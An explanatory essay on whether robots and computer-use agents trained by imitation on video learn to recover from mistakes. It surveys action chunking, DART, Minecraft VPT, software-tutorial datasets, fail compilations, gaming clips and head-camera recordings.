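Action chunking is one protection, and it requires no new data. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries out several of them before using a new observation. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from compounding in stable systems. A flawed policy that reacts at every step can keep amplifying its own errors, whereas the system has time to settle during a chunk. Fairly short chunks are enough, but the robot has to carry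 them out, so predicting eight actions and replanning after the first gives no such protection.

Robot arms can often satisfy the stability condition. When a policy commands a gripper position, a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards that position and absorbs small disturbances. In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate of policies trained on 100 expert demonstrations.

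Action chunking keeps small errors from growing, but it doesn't teach a robot what to do after a large one. The controller can return the gripper to its target, but it can't stand a knocked-over cup back up. An agent that learned from clean footage with chunking might knock over fewer cups but be no better at recovering when one fell.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

When chunking isn't enough, engineers can change the demonstrations. DART, a method from Laskey and colleagues, adds random noise to a person's commands while the person is controlling the robot. The noise moves the arm slightly off course, the person brings it back, and the recording includes a small recovery. Nobody has to label the robot's mistakes afterwards or wait for it to fail.

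The noise should resemble the errors that the trained robot will make. DART therefore trains a first policy on some demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the person's. It bases the noise on the average of (â − a)(â − a)ᵀ, where â is the policy's action and a is the person's. This matrix shows which commands the policy gets wrong and which errors occur together. The engineers then scale the noise to match the total error they expect from the final policy.

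Laskey and colleagues tested DART on a Toyota robot that had to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each condition. Behaviour cloning succeeded 49% of the time and DART 79%. When DART's noise was doubled, success fell to 72%, perhaps because people found the robot harder to control. Four demonstrators is a small sample, but the gain over behaviour cloning was large for the same number of demonstrations.

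In simulation, DART matched DAgger on four movement tasks. During data collection on the most complex task, a humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. Behaviour cloning did worse on the humanoid and on a two-legged walker. Spencer and colleagues succeeded with plain cloning on a similar walker, but that doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because Laskey and colleagues kept only 50 moments from each demonstration to make learning harder.

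Zhang and colleagues later explained why noise can work without repeatedly questioning the expert. Random disturbances push the system furthest in the directions where errors tend to grow, so the recording contains the corrections the learner will need most. Their proof covers systems that are unstable on their own, provided the systems respond smoothly and the expert can steady them.

Their method must record the action that the expert intended, without the noise, or the policy will learn to copy the disturbance. It must also include some runs without noise, because disturbed runs can drift away from the expert's usual path. Zhang and colleagues found that noise of equal strength in every direction was enough. Laskey and colleagues had found that such noise performed badly, possibly because they used a fixed amount that was too large for some tasks.

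Nobody can add this kind of noise to a video that already exists. DART works because the person sees the disturbance and responds to it, and the person in a finished video can't respond to anything new. An engineer could shake the picture, but the hands would move as before. Changing the actions inferred from the video would only make them wrong. Pomerleau could calculate his driver's response to a shifted view, but there is no comparable formula for a person's response to a slipping cup.

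Raw recordings contain some natural noise. When a builder's hand slips a little or a screw catches, the builder adjusts, which gives the learner an example of a small recovery much like those in DART. Re-shooting a step probably removes many of these adjustments too.

A simulator can sometimes provide corrections when no person is available to demonstrate them. *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single demonstration of a two-armed robot task. Software tries many altered versions of the movement in a physics simulator and discards those that fail. It favours successful runs that stray a moderate distance from the demonstration, and it removes near-duplicates. For a few risky moments, it also searches for a better corrective action.

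On a box-tilting task, policies trained on this data succeeded 82% of the time on a real robot, compared with 35% for policies whose training data varied only the starting positions. The method requires a simulator that models the contact between robot and object well, a test for success, and a demonstration that includes the robot's actions. Online tutorials don't include robot actions.

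## Games and software: agents trained on screen recordings

Screen recordings usually lack the user's actions too, but those actions are easier to work out than hand movements. The user has only a keyboard and mouse, or a touchscreen, and most inputs change the picture. If a K appears in a text box, the user almost certainly pressed the K key. An agent can also use the same keys as the person in the video, so nobody has to translate human movements into robot commands.

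Mistakes on a computer are often easy to reverse, and a researcher can put a computer into the same wrong state as many times as needed. This makes software a good place to test whether agents learn recoveries from video.

### Learning Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to add action labels to online video on a very large scale. The team, most of them at OpenAI, used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. They paid people to play normally while a program logged every key press and mouse movement, then trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

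An inverse dynamics model has an easier job than a policy because it can look ahead. For a video with T frames, the two models estimate different probabilities:

- inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)
- policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The policy receives only the frames up to time t, so it has to predict what the player will want to do next. The inverse dynamics model also receives the frames after t, so it only has to identify the action behind a change that has already happened. On recordings not used in training, it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained about 97% of the variation in mouse movements. In a later test, the researchers found little benefit from using more than 100 hours of logged play.

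The researchers then searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A filter reduced this to about 70,000 hours of "clean" footage. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an action, and the researchers trained a policy on the labelled footage by behaviour cloning.

Baker and colleagues counted footage as "clean" if it came from the computer version of the game, was played in "survival mode", where players start with nothing, and had no logos, watermarks or video of the player's face on top of the game. The definition did not depend on how well the person played. Contractors labelled 8,800 still images to train the filter, and a still image rarely shows whether a player has just made a mistake.

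The filter may still have changed the number of recoveries by accident. People who stream games live often show their faces in a corner of the screen, so the rule about faces may have removed a lot of unedited play. The researchers didn't report how much of the kept or removed footage was edited.

The labelling step doesn't require good play either. If a player digs out the wrong block and puts it back, the inverse dynamics model should label both actions, and the policy can learn both.

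### Before and after reinforcement learning

The policy that only copied video learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. In an hour of play, it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches that players need for most tools, while the human contractors made 5.44. It didn't get any further towards making tools.

Baker and colleagues trained the policy further on two smaller datasets. Training on web videos of the first few minutes of a game increased the number of crafting tables it made by a factor of 2.5. Training on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a simple house increased it by a factor of 213, and the policy began to make wooden and stone tools.

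The contractors' recordings were continuous, which could explain the gap, but so could other differences. Building a house requires a lot of crafting, the contractors' actions came from exact logs, and the policy had already trained on the early-game web videos as part of the 70,000 hours.

The largest gains came from reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays the game and receives rewards for useful results. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than twenty. An agent that started from the video policy, after extra training on early-game videos, improved a great deal over about 1.3 million games, while one that started with random behaviour earned almost no reward.

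| Item obtained | Agent after reinforcement learning | People with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% of games | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Those games add up to roughly 200,000 hours, almost three times as much play as in the filtered video. During them, the agent got into situations through its own mistakes and received less reward if it dropped an item or died. Reinforcement learning can therefore provide experience of recovery that the videos lack, at least in a game where failure does no harm. Baker and colleagues didn't measure how often the agent recovered from mistakes before or after this training, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from better recovery.

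The agent still needed the behaviour it had learned from video during practice. The researchers added a penalty for moving too far from that behaviour. Without this penalty, the agent forgot skills it would need later while it was practising the first ones, and its progress stalled at basic items such as planks and crafting tables.

### Turning software tutorials into actions

Software tutorials are a harder source than Minecraft videos because each program has its own buttons and menus. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) converted 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million steps. Each step has a screenshot, an action such as a click, and details such as its position. The researchers trained a fairly small model on these steps and then on human demonstrations with accurate labels.

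The model completed 15.8% of the 369 Linux desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 9.3% for a version trained only on the demonstrations. Leading agents now score far higher on this benchmark, so the result is mainly evidence that tutorials can help a small model.

Lu and colleagues looked for clear screen recordings in English, with captions and few overlays, and accepted a whole YouTube channel if at least 80% of its sampled videos passed. Software then kept stretches of at least six seconds in which the cursor was visible most of the time. The paper gives no rule for wrong clicks, undo actions or retries.

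Some recoveries are probably lost anyway because the labelling software misses them. In a test on 23 hours of recordings with known actions, it found 76% of clicks but only 8% of key presses other than ordinary typing. People often undo a mistake with Ctrl+Z or leave a menu with Escape, and these key presses are visible on screen only through their effects.

Suppose that a tutorial maker clicks the wrong button, presses Ctrl+Z and clicks the right button. If the software misses each action independently at the measured rates, the chance that it finds all three is:

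0.76 × 0.08 × 0.76 ≈ 5%

The chance that it finds both clicks but misses the undo is about 53%. An agent would then learn the wrong click as a normal step before the right one. Cutting the whole failed attempt from the video would have done less harm. If the person used an on-screen Undo button instead, the chance of finding all three actions would be about 44%.

This calculation is only a rough guide. The mined data contains 145,860 key presses, but Lu and colleagues don't report how many were undo commands.

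In the next stage of their system, GPT-5 writes a short first-person thought explaining each action, using the screen before and after the action and the narration from a minute before to a minute after. Lu and colleagues expect these thoughts to improve error detection and recovery, but their instructions to GPT-5 don't mention mistakes. GPT-5 may describe an error correctly if the narrator says "oops, wrong menu", but it may invent a sensible reason for a wrong click if the narrator says nothing.

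### Larger collections of tutorials

*Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) started with titles, descriptions and other metadata for 500 million YouTube videos and ended with 12.7 million trajectories, or sequences of steps towards a goal. Its filters favour polished teaching more strongly than those of Lu and colleagues.

A model scored the first minute of each candidate video out of 5 for relevance, clarity of instruction and picture quality. A video had to score at least 4.2 on all three. Videos scored highest for clarity when the narrator explained every action, and lower when the narration included chatter or imprecise language. For relevance, the researchers preferred videos that explained a feature to videos that completed a whole project. They also excluded most gaming videos and kept only videos shorter than 12 minutes.

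These tests would almost certainly reject a recording of a programmer muttering through two hours of debugging. They could still let through a tutorial with a mistake in its fifth minute, because the scoring model was not given that part of the video.

Xiong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to turn the selected videos into lists of steps. Their instructions require every completed task to end with a "finish" action, whose only allowed status is "success". The instructions include no way to mark an attempt as failed and no rule for undo actions or retries. Gemini could still list a wrong click and its repair as ordinary steps, but an agent trained on the list would have no label identifying the mistake.

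In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing the problem. For desktop videos, they prompt GPT-5.5 to list every real interaction and to count "brief detours" as part of the current task. The list should therefore include a visit to the wrong menu and the return from it. But they also ask for only "task-relevant" actions, which could lead the model to leave out a wrong click. They don't say which instruction takes priority or give a separate rule for undo actions or retries.

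The system may miss failed clicks with no visible effect at an earlier stage, because it looks for actions when a small part of the screen changes, and a click on a greyed-out button may change nothing. Xie and colleagues tell GPT-5.5 to ignore changes caused by video cuts, which reduces the risk that it will invent an action to explain an edit.

Their data would allow a quick first count of recoveries in published tutorials. Among almost 940,000 steps, the listed actions for going back in a browser or phone app occur 1,948 times, or about 0.2%. This figure doesn't measure how often people recover from mistakes, because they also go back during normal browsing and undo mistakes in other ways. But the records include the keys each person pressed, so researchers could search for Ctrl+Z, watch a sample of the matching clips and check what went wrong before each one.

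In the same report, Xie and colleagues collected examples in which the button or other target was missing from the screen, but left them out of the training mixture, so the model trained only on possible tasks. When tested on 54 items that asked for a target that wasn't there, it declined none of them, while the original model had declined three. The difference is tiny, but the researchers also connect the failure to the omitted examples.

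### What the benchmarks test

An agent can improve on a software benchmark without learning to recover from mistakes. Some benchmarks, such as AgentNetBench and AndroidControl, make recovery impossible to observe because they use recorded tasks. At each step, the model receives a screenshot from the recording and chooses the next action. If it clicks the wrong button at step 3, it still receives the screenshot that follows the correct click at step 4.

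OSWorld and AndroidWorld test agents on working computers and phones, so an agent has to deal with the results of its own actions. The table gives success rates with and without training on tutorial videos.

| Video dataset | Benchmark | Without videos | With videos | Can a mistake affect the next screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAgentTrek | OSWorld-Verified | 9.3% | 15.8% | Yes |
| VideoAgentTrek | AgentNetBench | 64.1% | 69.3% | No |
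| Video2GUI | OSWorld | 10.4% | 12.3% | Yes |
| Video2GUI | AndroidWorld | 23.3% | 31.9% | Yes |
| T2T | AndroidControl | 72.6% | 80.4% | No |
| T2T | AgentNetBench | 63.6% | 65.2% | No |

The rows aren't directly comparable. In the first four, the model trained without videos still learned from human demonstrations, while the T2T researchers compared their model with one that had received no extra training. They leave tests on working devices to future work.

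The gains on working devices show that tutorials help even when mistakes have consequences, but they don't show why. An agent that makes fewer mistakes will complete more tasks even if it is no better at repairing them.

When Xiong and colleagues removed the part of training that covered whole sequences of steps, success on AndroidWorld fell from 31.9% to 24.1%, while scores on single-step tests changed much less. Remembering earlier steps would help an agent notice that it had gone wrong, but it would also help with any long task that went to plan.

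Lu and colleagues make a stronger claim about recovery, that long videos taught their agent to "persist through intermediate failures" and correct errors. When they allowed the agent up to 50 actions per task instead of 20, its success rate rose from 14.1% to 15.8%, while the version without video training stayed at about 9.3%.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The agent solved 57 tasks in one run with the longer limit, compared with 49, 51 and 53 in three runs with the shorter one. The few extra successes could be due to chance, or to tasks that need more than 20 actions. To support the claim, the researchers would have to count how often the agent made a mistake and then repaired it in its successful attempts.

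### FDM-1 and the case for ordinary screen recordings

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, published in February 2026, describes FDM-1, an agent trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings. The company sought a much wider range of footage than tutorials, and points to the film editing, coding livestreams and game playthroughs that have built up online. It doesn't say how much of each the collection contains, or how much of the footage is edited.

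A collection with many debugging-heavy livestreams would contain far more repairs than an equally large collection of short tutorials.

Standard Intelligence trained FDM-1 using the same general method as the Minecraft agent. It trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, then used that model to label web video. The inverse dynamics model first labels the actions it predicts with most confidence, then uses those labels to infer the rest. This helps with actions such as copying text, which may leave no trace on the screen until the user pastes the text.

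The company also records actions in finer detail than the tutorial projects do. FDM-1 uses 30 frames per second and treats every key press and release as a separate event. If someone types "recieve", deletes four letters and retypes them correctly, the labels can include every step of the correction. Lu and colleagues merge short runs of input into single actions, so their data may show only that the person typed a word. Merging can therefore remove small recoveries from the data even when nobody has edited the recording.

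Devansh Pandey, a co-founder of Standard Intelligence, said in an interview on the live technology talk show TBPN on 24 February 2026 that recordings of people using computers have "error correction built into" them, because people make mistakes and then have to fix them. Most text on the internet doesn't show the writer's mistakes and corrections. Pandey expects an agent trained on screen recordings to work for ten minutes at a time, fixing small errors as it goes.

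The argument is strong for the company's own recordings. Pandey described an app that runs in the background and logs the screen, keys and mouse while staff and contractors use their computers. Nobody edits those recordings for an audience, and people who aren't giving a demonstration have less reason to hide mistakes. For web video, the argument depends on what the uploader left in, because a polished tutorial, like a finished essay, omits the failed attempts and corrections that went into it.

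Pandey presented this as an expectation, and neither the interview nor the company's post reports a test of recovery. The demonstrations show FDM-1 making a gear in a 3D modelling program, searching a mock banking app for bugs and steering a car with arrow keys, but not what it does after a mistake.

Standard Intelligence compared agents trained on contractors' recordings with agents trained on automatically labelled video. The agents trained on automatically labelled video did better on tasks that mainly required mouse control, but improved more slowly on typing and language tasks. The company attributes the slower improvement to errors in the automatic labels. The contractor dataset was so small that training on it had to stop early. Because the datasets differed in size, labels and content, the comparison can't show what effect editing has.

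### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares edited and unedited recordings of the same work, or starts an agent in a wrong state to see whether it recovers. Baker and colleagues trained some Minecraft policies on up to 1,000 hours of contractors' play and others on 5,000 hours or more of web video, so the policies differed in both the source and the amount of their training data.

The researchers did find one sign that the two kinds of footage differ. After seven passes through the web video, the policy began to predict the contractors' actions less accurately, although its own play didn't get worse. They suggest that the contractors played differently or that their recordings looked different. Editing could be part of the reason, but nobody has checked.

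A direct test would be practical with software:

1. People carry out several thousand ordinary tasks while a program records the screen and logs every input. The logs remove the need for an inverse dynamics model, so labelling errors can't affect the result.
2. Professional editors turn copies of the recordings into tutorials, cutting what they would normally cut. The researchers remove the same periods from the logs and split the recordings at each cut.
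3. The researchers train the same model separately on the raw recordings and on the edited ones.
4. Each agent attempts new tasks, sometimes from a normal start and sometimes from a wrong state, such as a spreadsheet with a formula pasted over the data.

Two more versions of the training data would make the results easier to interpret. Because editing shortens the recordings, one version should contain raw recordings of randomly selected tasks, with the same total length as the tutorials. In the other, the agent would see all the raw footage, but the training program would not reward it for copying the mistakes, so it would learn from the repair without learning to paste the formula in the wrong place.

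Some of the wrong states should come from people's mistakes in recordings kept out of training. Others should come from the agents' failed runs, because agents may make mistakes that people don't. Standard Intelligence already has a suitable test system, which can save the complete state of a virtual computer, make thousands of copies and start an agent from each one.

The main measure would be how often an agent completes the task from a wrong state. The researchers should also count how often it undoes correct work, because an agent that has seen many repairs might make unnecessary ones. If the true recovery rates were 40% and 50%, the researchers would need to test each agent from about 400 different wrong states to compare them reliably. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since two agents trained on identical data can differ by chance.

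If the agent trained on tutorials did as well as the others from a normal start but worse from wrong states, editing would be the likely cause. If the agent trained on raw footage did worse in both situations, copying people's mistakes probably hurt it more than learning from their recoveries helped. Testing the version that doesn't copy mistakes would then show whether the recoveries help on their own. If all the agents recovered equally well, they might have learned how to undo mistakes from the original model's training text and images. Clean tutorials would then be less of a problem for software agents than the theory suggests.

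## Fail compilations and gaming highlights

Tutorial makers often cut their mistakes, but people also share many videos because something went wrong in them. YouTube "fail" compilations show, for example, one person tripping while jumping off a raft and another walking into a gate arm he hasn't seen. Gamers save and share their crashes as well as their victories. Internet video therefore includes failures, but it may not include the recoveries that should follow them.

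### The Oops! dataset

Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, built a dataset from fail compilations to study whether a computer can tell a deliberate action from an accident. The dataset has 20,338 clips, totalling more than 50 hours. They argued that ordinary video datasets are biased towards success because the people in them are usually competent.

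The researchers used software to split each compilation wherever the scene changed. They discarded clips shorter than 3 seconds, which were unlikely to contain a complete scene, and clips longer than 30 seconds, which probably contained several. The median length of the remaining clips is 7.6 seconds.

They then paid online workers to mark the moment when each failure began. Three workers marked each clip and reported whether it contained an accident. The researchers removed clips in which most workers saw no failure. They also removed clips in which the failure came at the very beginning or end, since this suggested that the software had split the video in the wrong place. They released 7,368 labelled clips for training and 6,739 for testing, and left the rest unlabelled.

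The workers' marks for the start of a failure typically differed by about half a second, or 6.6% of the clip. When a fourth worker marked the test clips, the new mark fell within one second of an earlier one 88% of the time, and within a quarter of a second 62% of the time. So people can reliably label the start of a failure, at least in clips where it is obvious. But nobody marked where the failure ended or what the person did next.

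### What the clips show after the accident

Most of the clips are too short to contain a long recovery. In tests by Epstein and colleagues, a rule that always guessed the same point, near the middle of the clip, came within one second of where a worker had marked the start of the failure 53% of the time. If a failure starts halfway through a clip of median length, only 3.8 seconds remain for the accident, its aftermath and any recovery. Someone who stumbles could regain their balance in that time, but a builder couldn't back out a crooked screw and drive it in again.

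The original videos may have continued longer, but whoever made the compilation had probably already trimmed them. The 30-second limit would then have excluded any clip with a slow repair. If the compilation cut to a second attempt, the splitting software would probably have put it in a separate clip.

*Black Swan* (2024), a test of how well AI models explain surprising events, reuses 1,655 of these clips and divides each into a lead-up, an event and an aftermath. The aftermath is the last fifth of the clip, which is less than two seconds at the median length, and the researchers found that it generally shows only the outcome. In one example, a man takes a box of wine from a storeroom shelf. By the end, the shelf has tipped and its contents are all over the floor, but the clip doesn't show anyone cleaning up.

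This isn't a count of recoveries, because the researchers set the length of the aftermath by a fixed rule and didn't label what people did in it. Some clips do show people trying to recover. Epstein and colleagues describe one in which a person falls into a fountain and then falls again while getting out.

Existing labels would allow a better estimate. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) selected 818 Oops! clips with a clearly visible fall and labelled every moment with one of 16 activities, with separate labels for falling, remaining on the ground after a fall, and standing up. The paper doesn't report how many falls are followed by standing up before the clip ends, but anyone with the data could count them. The count would still include skateboarders who stand up but never retry the trick.

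Other researchers have labelled the clips in a way that leaves no place for recoveries. In *Tragedy Plus Time*, Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang (2022) named the intended action and the failure in 2,100 Oops! clips, then trained a network to find when each occurred. Training penalises the network unless it places the intended action before the failure. If a cyclist falls off, gets back on and rides away, riding away is an intended action after the failure, so it doesn't fit the scheme.

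The clips are still useful for recognising failures. Schneider and colleagues trained a network on CMDFall, a dataset in which 50 people fell on purpose, and scored it out of 100, penalising both missed falls and false alarms. The network scored 93.0 on new recordings from the same dataset but 52.3 on the Oops! clips. A network trained on several staged datasets and computer-generated videos scored 65.6, and adding about 80 real accidents to its training raised its score to 76.0.

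Datasets in which people make mistakes on purpose may therefore be a poor substitute for footage of real failures. But learning to recognise a failure, such as a fall, doesn't necessarily teach a robot how to recover from it.

### TRACC: copying the part before the failure

A robot may not need to see a recovery if it can work out what the person was trying to do. *Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2020) argues that a model needs examples of failure to learn the difference between what people do and what they intend. The researchers added written descriptions of goals and failures to Oops! to test this ability.

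Idrees and Choi apply the idea to humanoid robots with a method they call TRACC, short for "Track-and-Complete". It learns a skill from a single failed video by copying the useful beginning and working out the rest through practice. All of the practice and testing takes place in a physics simulator:

1. Software reconstructs the person's movement in three dimensions, adapts it to the body of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, and places it in a simulated version of the scene.
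2. GPT-5 looks at frames from the video and infers the intended outcome. It writes three possible reward functions for reaching that outcome, and estimates a short period during which the movement stops being useful.
3. A policy learns to copy the person's movement. It first practises from random moments in the video, then only from the start, so that it has to deal with its own accumulated errors.
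4. The policy practises the whole task. In each run, the computer picks a random time τ from GPT-5's estimated period. Until τ, the policy earns rewards for copying the person and for approaching the goal. After τ, only the goal counts.

The reward at each moment is:

reward = goal reward + λ × copying reward

The weight λ starts at 0.5, falls to zero over the last 10% of the time before τ, and stays there. The policy receives τ as an input, so it can prepare for when it no longer has a movement to copy. For the football video, the goal reward included credit for touching the ball, sending it towards the goal and staying upright.

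Idrees and Choi define the "point of no return" as the last moment when the person's movement still helps complete the task. They measure it after training by trying many values of τ and taking the latest one with the best success rate.

They chose six failed attempts from Oops! and wrote the success tests by hand, so that GPT-5's rewards wouldn't be judged by tests GPT-5 had also written. For comparison, they trained policies with the same goal rewards but no movement to copy.

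| Task | Test for success | Goal reward only | TRACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | Hits it at 2 metres per second or faster, then stays upright for 2 seconds | 0% | 99.3% |
| Kick a football into a goal | Ball goes in, robot stays upright for 2 seconds | 0% | 100% |
| Backflip | Turns fully upside down, lands on both feet and stays upright for 2 seconds | 0% | 41.7% |
| Jump onto a box | Both feet on top, upright for 2 seconds | 0% | 75.8% |
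| Handstand | Feet at least 40 cm above the pelvis for half a second | 0% | 56.3% |
| Walk along a log | Travels at least 1 metre without falling | 0% | 100% |

The policies trained without a movement to copy nearly always survived to the end of the run, but they never completed a task. This is good evidence that the beginning of a failed attempt can help. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers chose the goal rewards that worked best alongside copying, and different rewards might have suited the other policies better. They also didn't train a robot on a successful video of each task, so the results don't show how much worse a robot does when it learns from a failure instead.

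Some of the failed videos contained most of the skill. GPT-5 estimated that the handstand began to go wrong after about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, but the policy did best when it copied the person until about 6.7 seconds. By then the robot was upside down on its hands and only had to hold the position. The backflip also succeeded more often when copying continued until the robot was upside down. When copying stopped earlier, the policy tended to jump backwards and land without flipping, because GPT-5's reward gave little credit for turning over.

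TRACC depends on two stated assumptions about the video: the person does something useful before failing, and the intended outcome is possible in the simulator. The outcome must also be clear from the picture and easy to express in measurements such as height, speed and contact. Getting a ball into a goal meets these conditions. But a builder who drops a bracket might have been putting a shelf up or taking it down, and if GPT-5 inferred the wrong goal, the robot could learn the wrong task.

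Even with the right goal, TRACC mainly teaches a robot to avoid the person's failure. Each practice run for the full task starts at the beginning of the movement, before anything has gone wrong. A robot trained this way on the crooked screw example would learn to drive a screw in straight, but it wouldn't be trained to back out one that was already crooked.

The target-kicking policy may be a partial exception. It still succeeded when it copied the person for longer than GPT-5 had recommended, and Idrees and Choi take this as a sign that it had learned to recover when it began to fall. If so, it learned this in the simulator, since the video contained only a failed attempt.

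### Clips that gamers choose to save

Gaming highlights are a much larger source of failures. Medal is a program that records games in the background and saves roughly the last 30 seconds when a player presses a button. General Intuition, a company that grew out of Medal, trains agents and world models on these clips. Medal has 12 million users and has accumulated 3.8 billion clips, according to *World Models & General Intuition* (2025), Latent Space's interview with General Intuition's founder, Pim de Witte.

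The clips have some advantages over ordinary web video. Medal records the player's actions, so General Intuition doesn't have to infer them from the picture. Players also don't have to decide to start recording, which de Witte thinks makes them behave more naturally.

De Witte argues in the interview that players' choices fill the collection with "negative events and adversity". He compares the collection to the data that carmakers want, which includes crashes but not ten hours of driving through a desert. The clips show people at their best and worst. Uploaders often mention a crash in the title, which makes the clip easy to find.

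The collection plausibly contains many failures, but de Witte gives no count of them, and he also describes the clips as a record of "peak human performance". The World Economic Forum's profile of the company, *general intuition*, calls each clip a "unique, action-packed highlight". That description fits both triumphs and disasters, so it doesn't show how common either is.

The interview offers some evidence of recovery. De Witte showed the interviewer an agent that learned only by imitation and had about four seconds of memory. It got stuck while moving around a game, then freed itself. A later version did something a human player would never do and also got itself unstuck. By contrast, the Super Mario Bros. agents trained by behaviour cloning stayed pressed against obstacles.

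Still, these were a few moments from a private demonstration. De Witte didn't say how often the agents failed to free themselves or compare them with agents trained on complete gaming sessions. The demonstrated agents could have learned to get unstuck from ordinary movement in the clips rather than from the dramatic failures.

The save button also makes recoveries less likely to appear, because it saves only what has already happened. A player who presses it immediately after a crash keeps the 30 seconds before the crash and almost nothing after it. If the player waits 10 seconds, the clip has 20 seconds from before the crash and 10 from after. In many games, even a longer wait wouldn't capture a recovery, because the character dies and starts again somewhere else.

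General Intuition may not need the clips to show recoveries. It plans to load clips into a world model so that an agent can take over before a crash, try different actions and be rewarded for doing well. The agent could then learn to recover through practice, as the Minecraft agent could during reinforcement learning. This would work only if the world model correctly predicts which actions lead to another crash. De Witte described this as work in progress and gave no results.

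### Dramatic failures and small repairs

Selection can make one kind of failure more common and another rarer. Schneider and colleagues warn that the Oops! clips contain too many spectacular falls, such as those from heights or during sports, compared with everyday trips and stumbles. Medal's users also select what they save. De Witte estimates that three hours of play might produce two or three minutes of clips, less than 2% of the session. His interviewer pointed out that much of playing a game is boring and never gets saved.

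Suppose that someone spends three hours on a truck-driving game. Spectacular crashes take up 2 minutes, and small slips and repairs, such as clipping a kerb and steering back, take up 20. The player saves 3 minutes of video, including 1 minute of crashes and 6 seconds of small repairs. The selection ratio used earlier for edited tutorials gives very different results for the two:

- crashes: (1 ÷ 2) ÷ (3 ÷ 180) = 30
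- small repairs: (0.1 ÷ 20) ÷ (3 ÷ 180) = 0.3

In this invented example, crashes are 30 times as common in the clips as in the session, while small repairs are less than a third as common. Medal couldn't easily supply real numbers, because its software keeps the session in memory and saves only the part the player chooses. Researchers would need volunteers who agreed to save whole sessions.

Examples of small corrections could help keep an agent's errors from compounding, but a player has little reason to save a clip of a truck drifting towards the kerb and steering back. The agent can't learn to steer back from a clip of a truck already on its roof.

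## Head-camera recordings of ordinary work

A builder who wears a camera all day doesn't choose which moments to save, so if a screw slips and she drives it in again, the camera records both the slip and the repair. It also records small repairs that a gamer would have no reason to keep.

Raw egocentric recordings are appealing because continuous footage of people working should also capture their mistakes and how they fix them. Loginova and Keller (2026) make a similar case in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* for software that monitors people following a procedure. They argue that software trained only on ideal performances can fail in real kitchens and workshops, where people skip steps and pick up the wrong tool, so training footage should include natural errors and the recoveries that follow.

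The companies and laboratories that collect this footage cut it before it reaches the learner, but the argument holds only if the footage is still continuous at that point.

### From home kitchens to paid shifts

The first large egocentric datasets were meant for research on recognising everyday activities. EPIC-KITCHENS consists of unscripted recordings that people made in their own kitchens, and Ego4D covers daily life more broadly, in nine countries. The collections that appeared in 2026 are mainly for training robots, and several are much larger.

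For the first release of *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), 12,227 people wore a phone on their heads while doing their own work, such as bricklaying, sewing or engine repair. Each recording has a named task but no script. For *RoboCap-10k*, Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) had employees wear a 250-gram hat with six cameras during their normal paid shifts of 6 to 12 hours. They say the work was not "scripted, staged, or repeated for the camera", which rules out the re-shooting that makes tutorials so clean. They also mention EgoSuite-Open100K, which has released the first 10,000 of a planned 100,000 hours from head and wrist cameras.

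*HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) is far larger, at one million hours, mostly because it uses a different kind of source. Deng and Zhou searched video platforms with a growing list of keywords, then added existing datasets and some of their own recordings. The dataset mixes first-person and third-person video.

| Dataset | Hours | What it shows | Scripted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 37 people in their own kitchens | No |
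| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 people in daily life | No |
| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 | Employees on paid shifts in 11 countries | No |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 people, mostly at work | Task named, but not scripted |
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Web video, existing datasets and new recordings | Varies |

The web video in HumanNet may already contain all the cuts that tutorial makers and compilers make, so HumanNet's million hours can't be counted as a million hours of raw recording.

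Even unscripted footage may contain few mistakes. A machinist sewing a familiar seam may rarely need to correct an error, much like Pomerleau's driver, who kept to the middle of the road and so never showed the network how to get back there. People may also behave differently on camera. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody uses the footage to judge individual workers, which should give workers less reason to hide errors. HubEgo's contributors control their own phones, and the median contributor recorded only 21.3 minutes in total. Some may wait until everything is ready before they start recording, or stop when a job goes badly.

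### What the curators cut

HubEgo's software uses a vision-language model to find the parts of each recording in which the person's hands are doing the named task, and keeps only those parts. It also drops recordings in which the hands are mostly out of frame, and cuts every long stretch without hands from the rest. For privacy, it removes moments that show children, other people's faces or private documents. The 41,688 recordings that remain yield 72,754 episodes with a median length of 4.9 minutes. Amirian and colleagues do not release the discarded footage.

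RoboCap-10k relies more on trained annotators, who cut idle time, walking between work points, and blocked or unstable views. A clip must last at least 10 seconds, show active work with both hands, and have usable tracking of both hands and the head. The median clip lasts 17.8 seconds.

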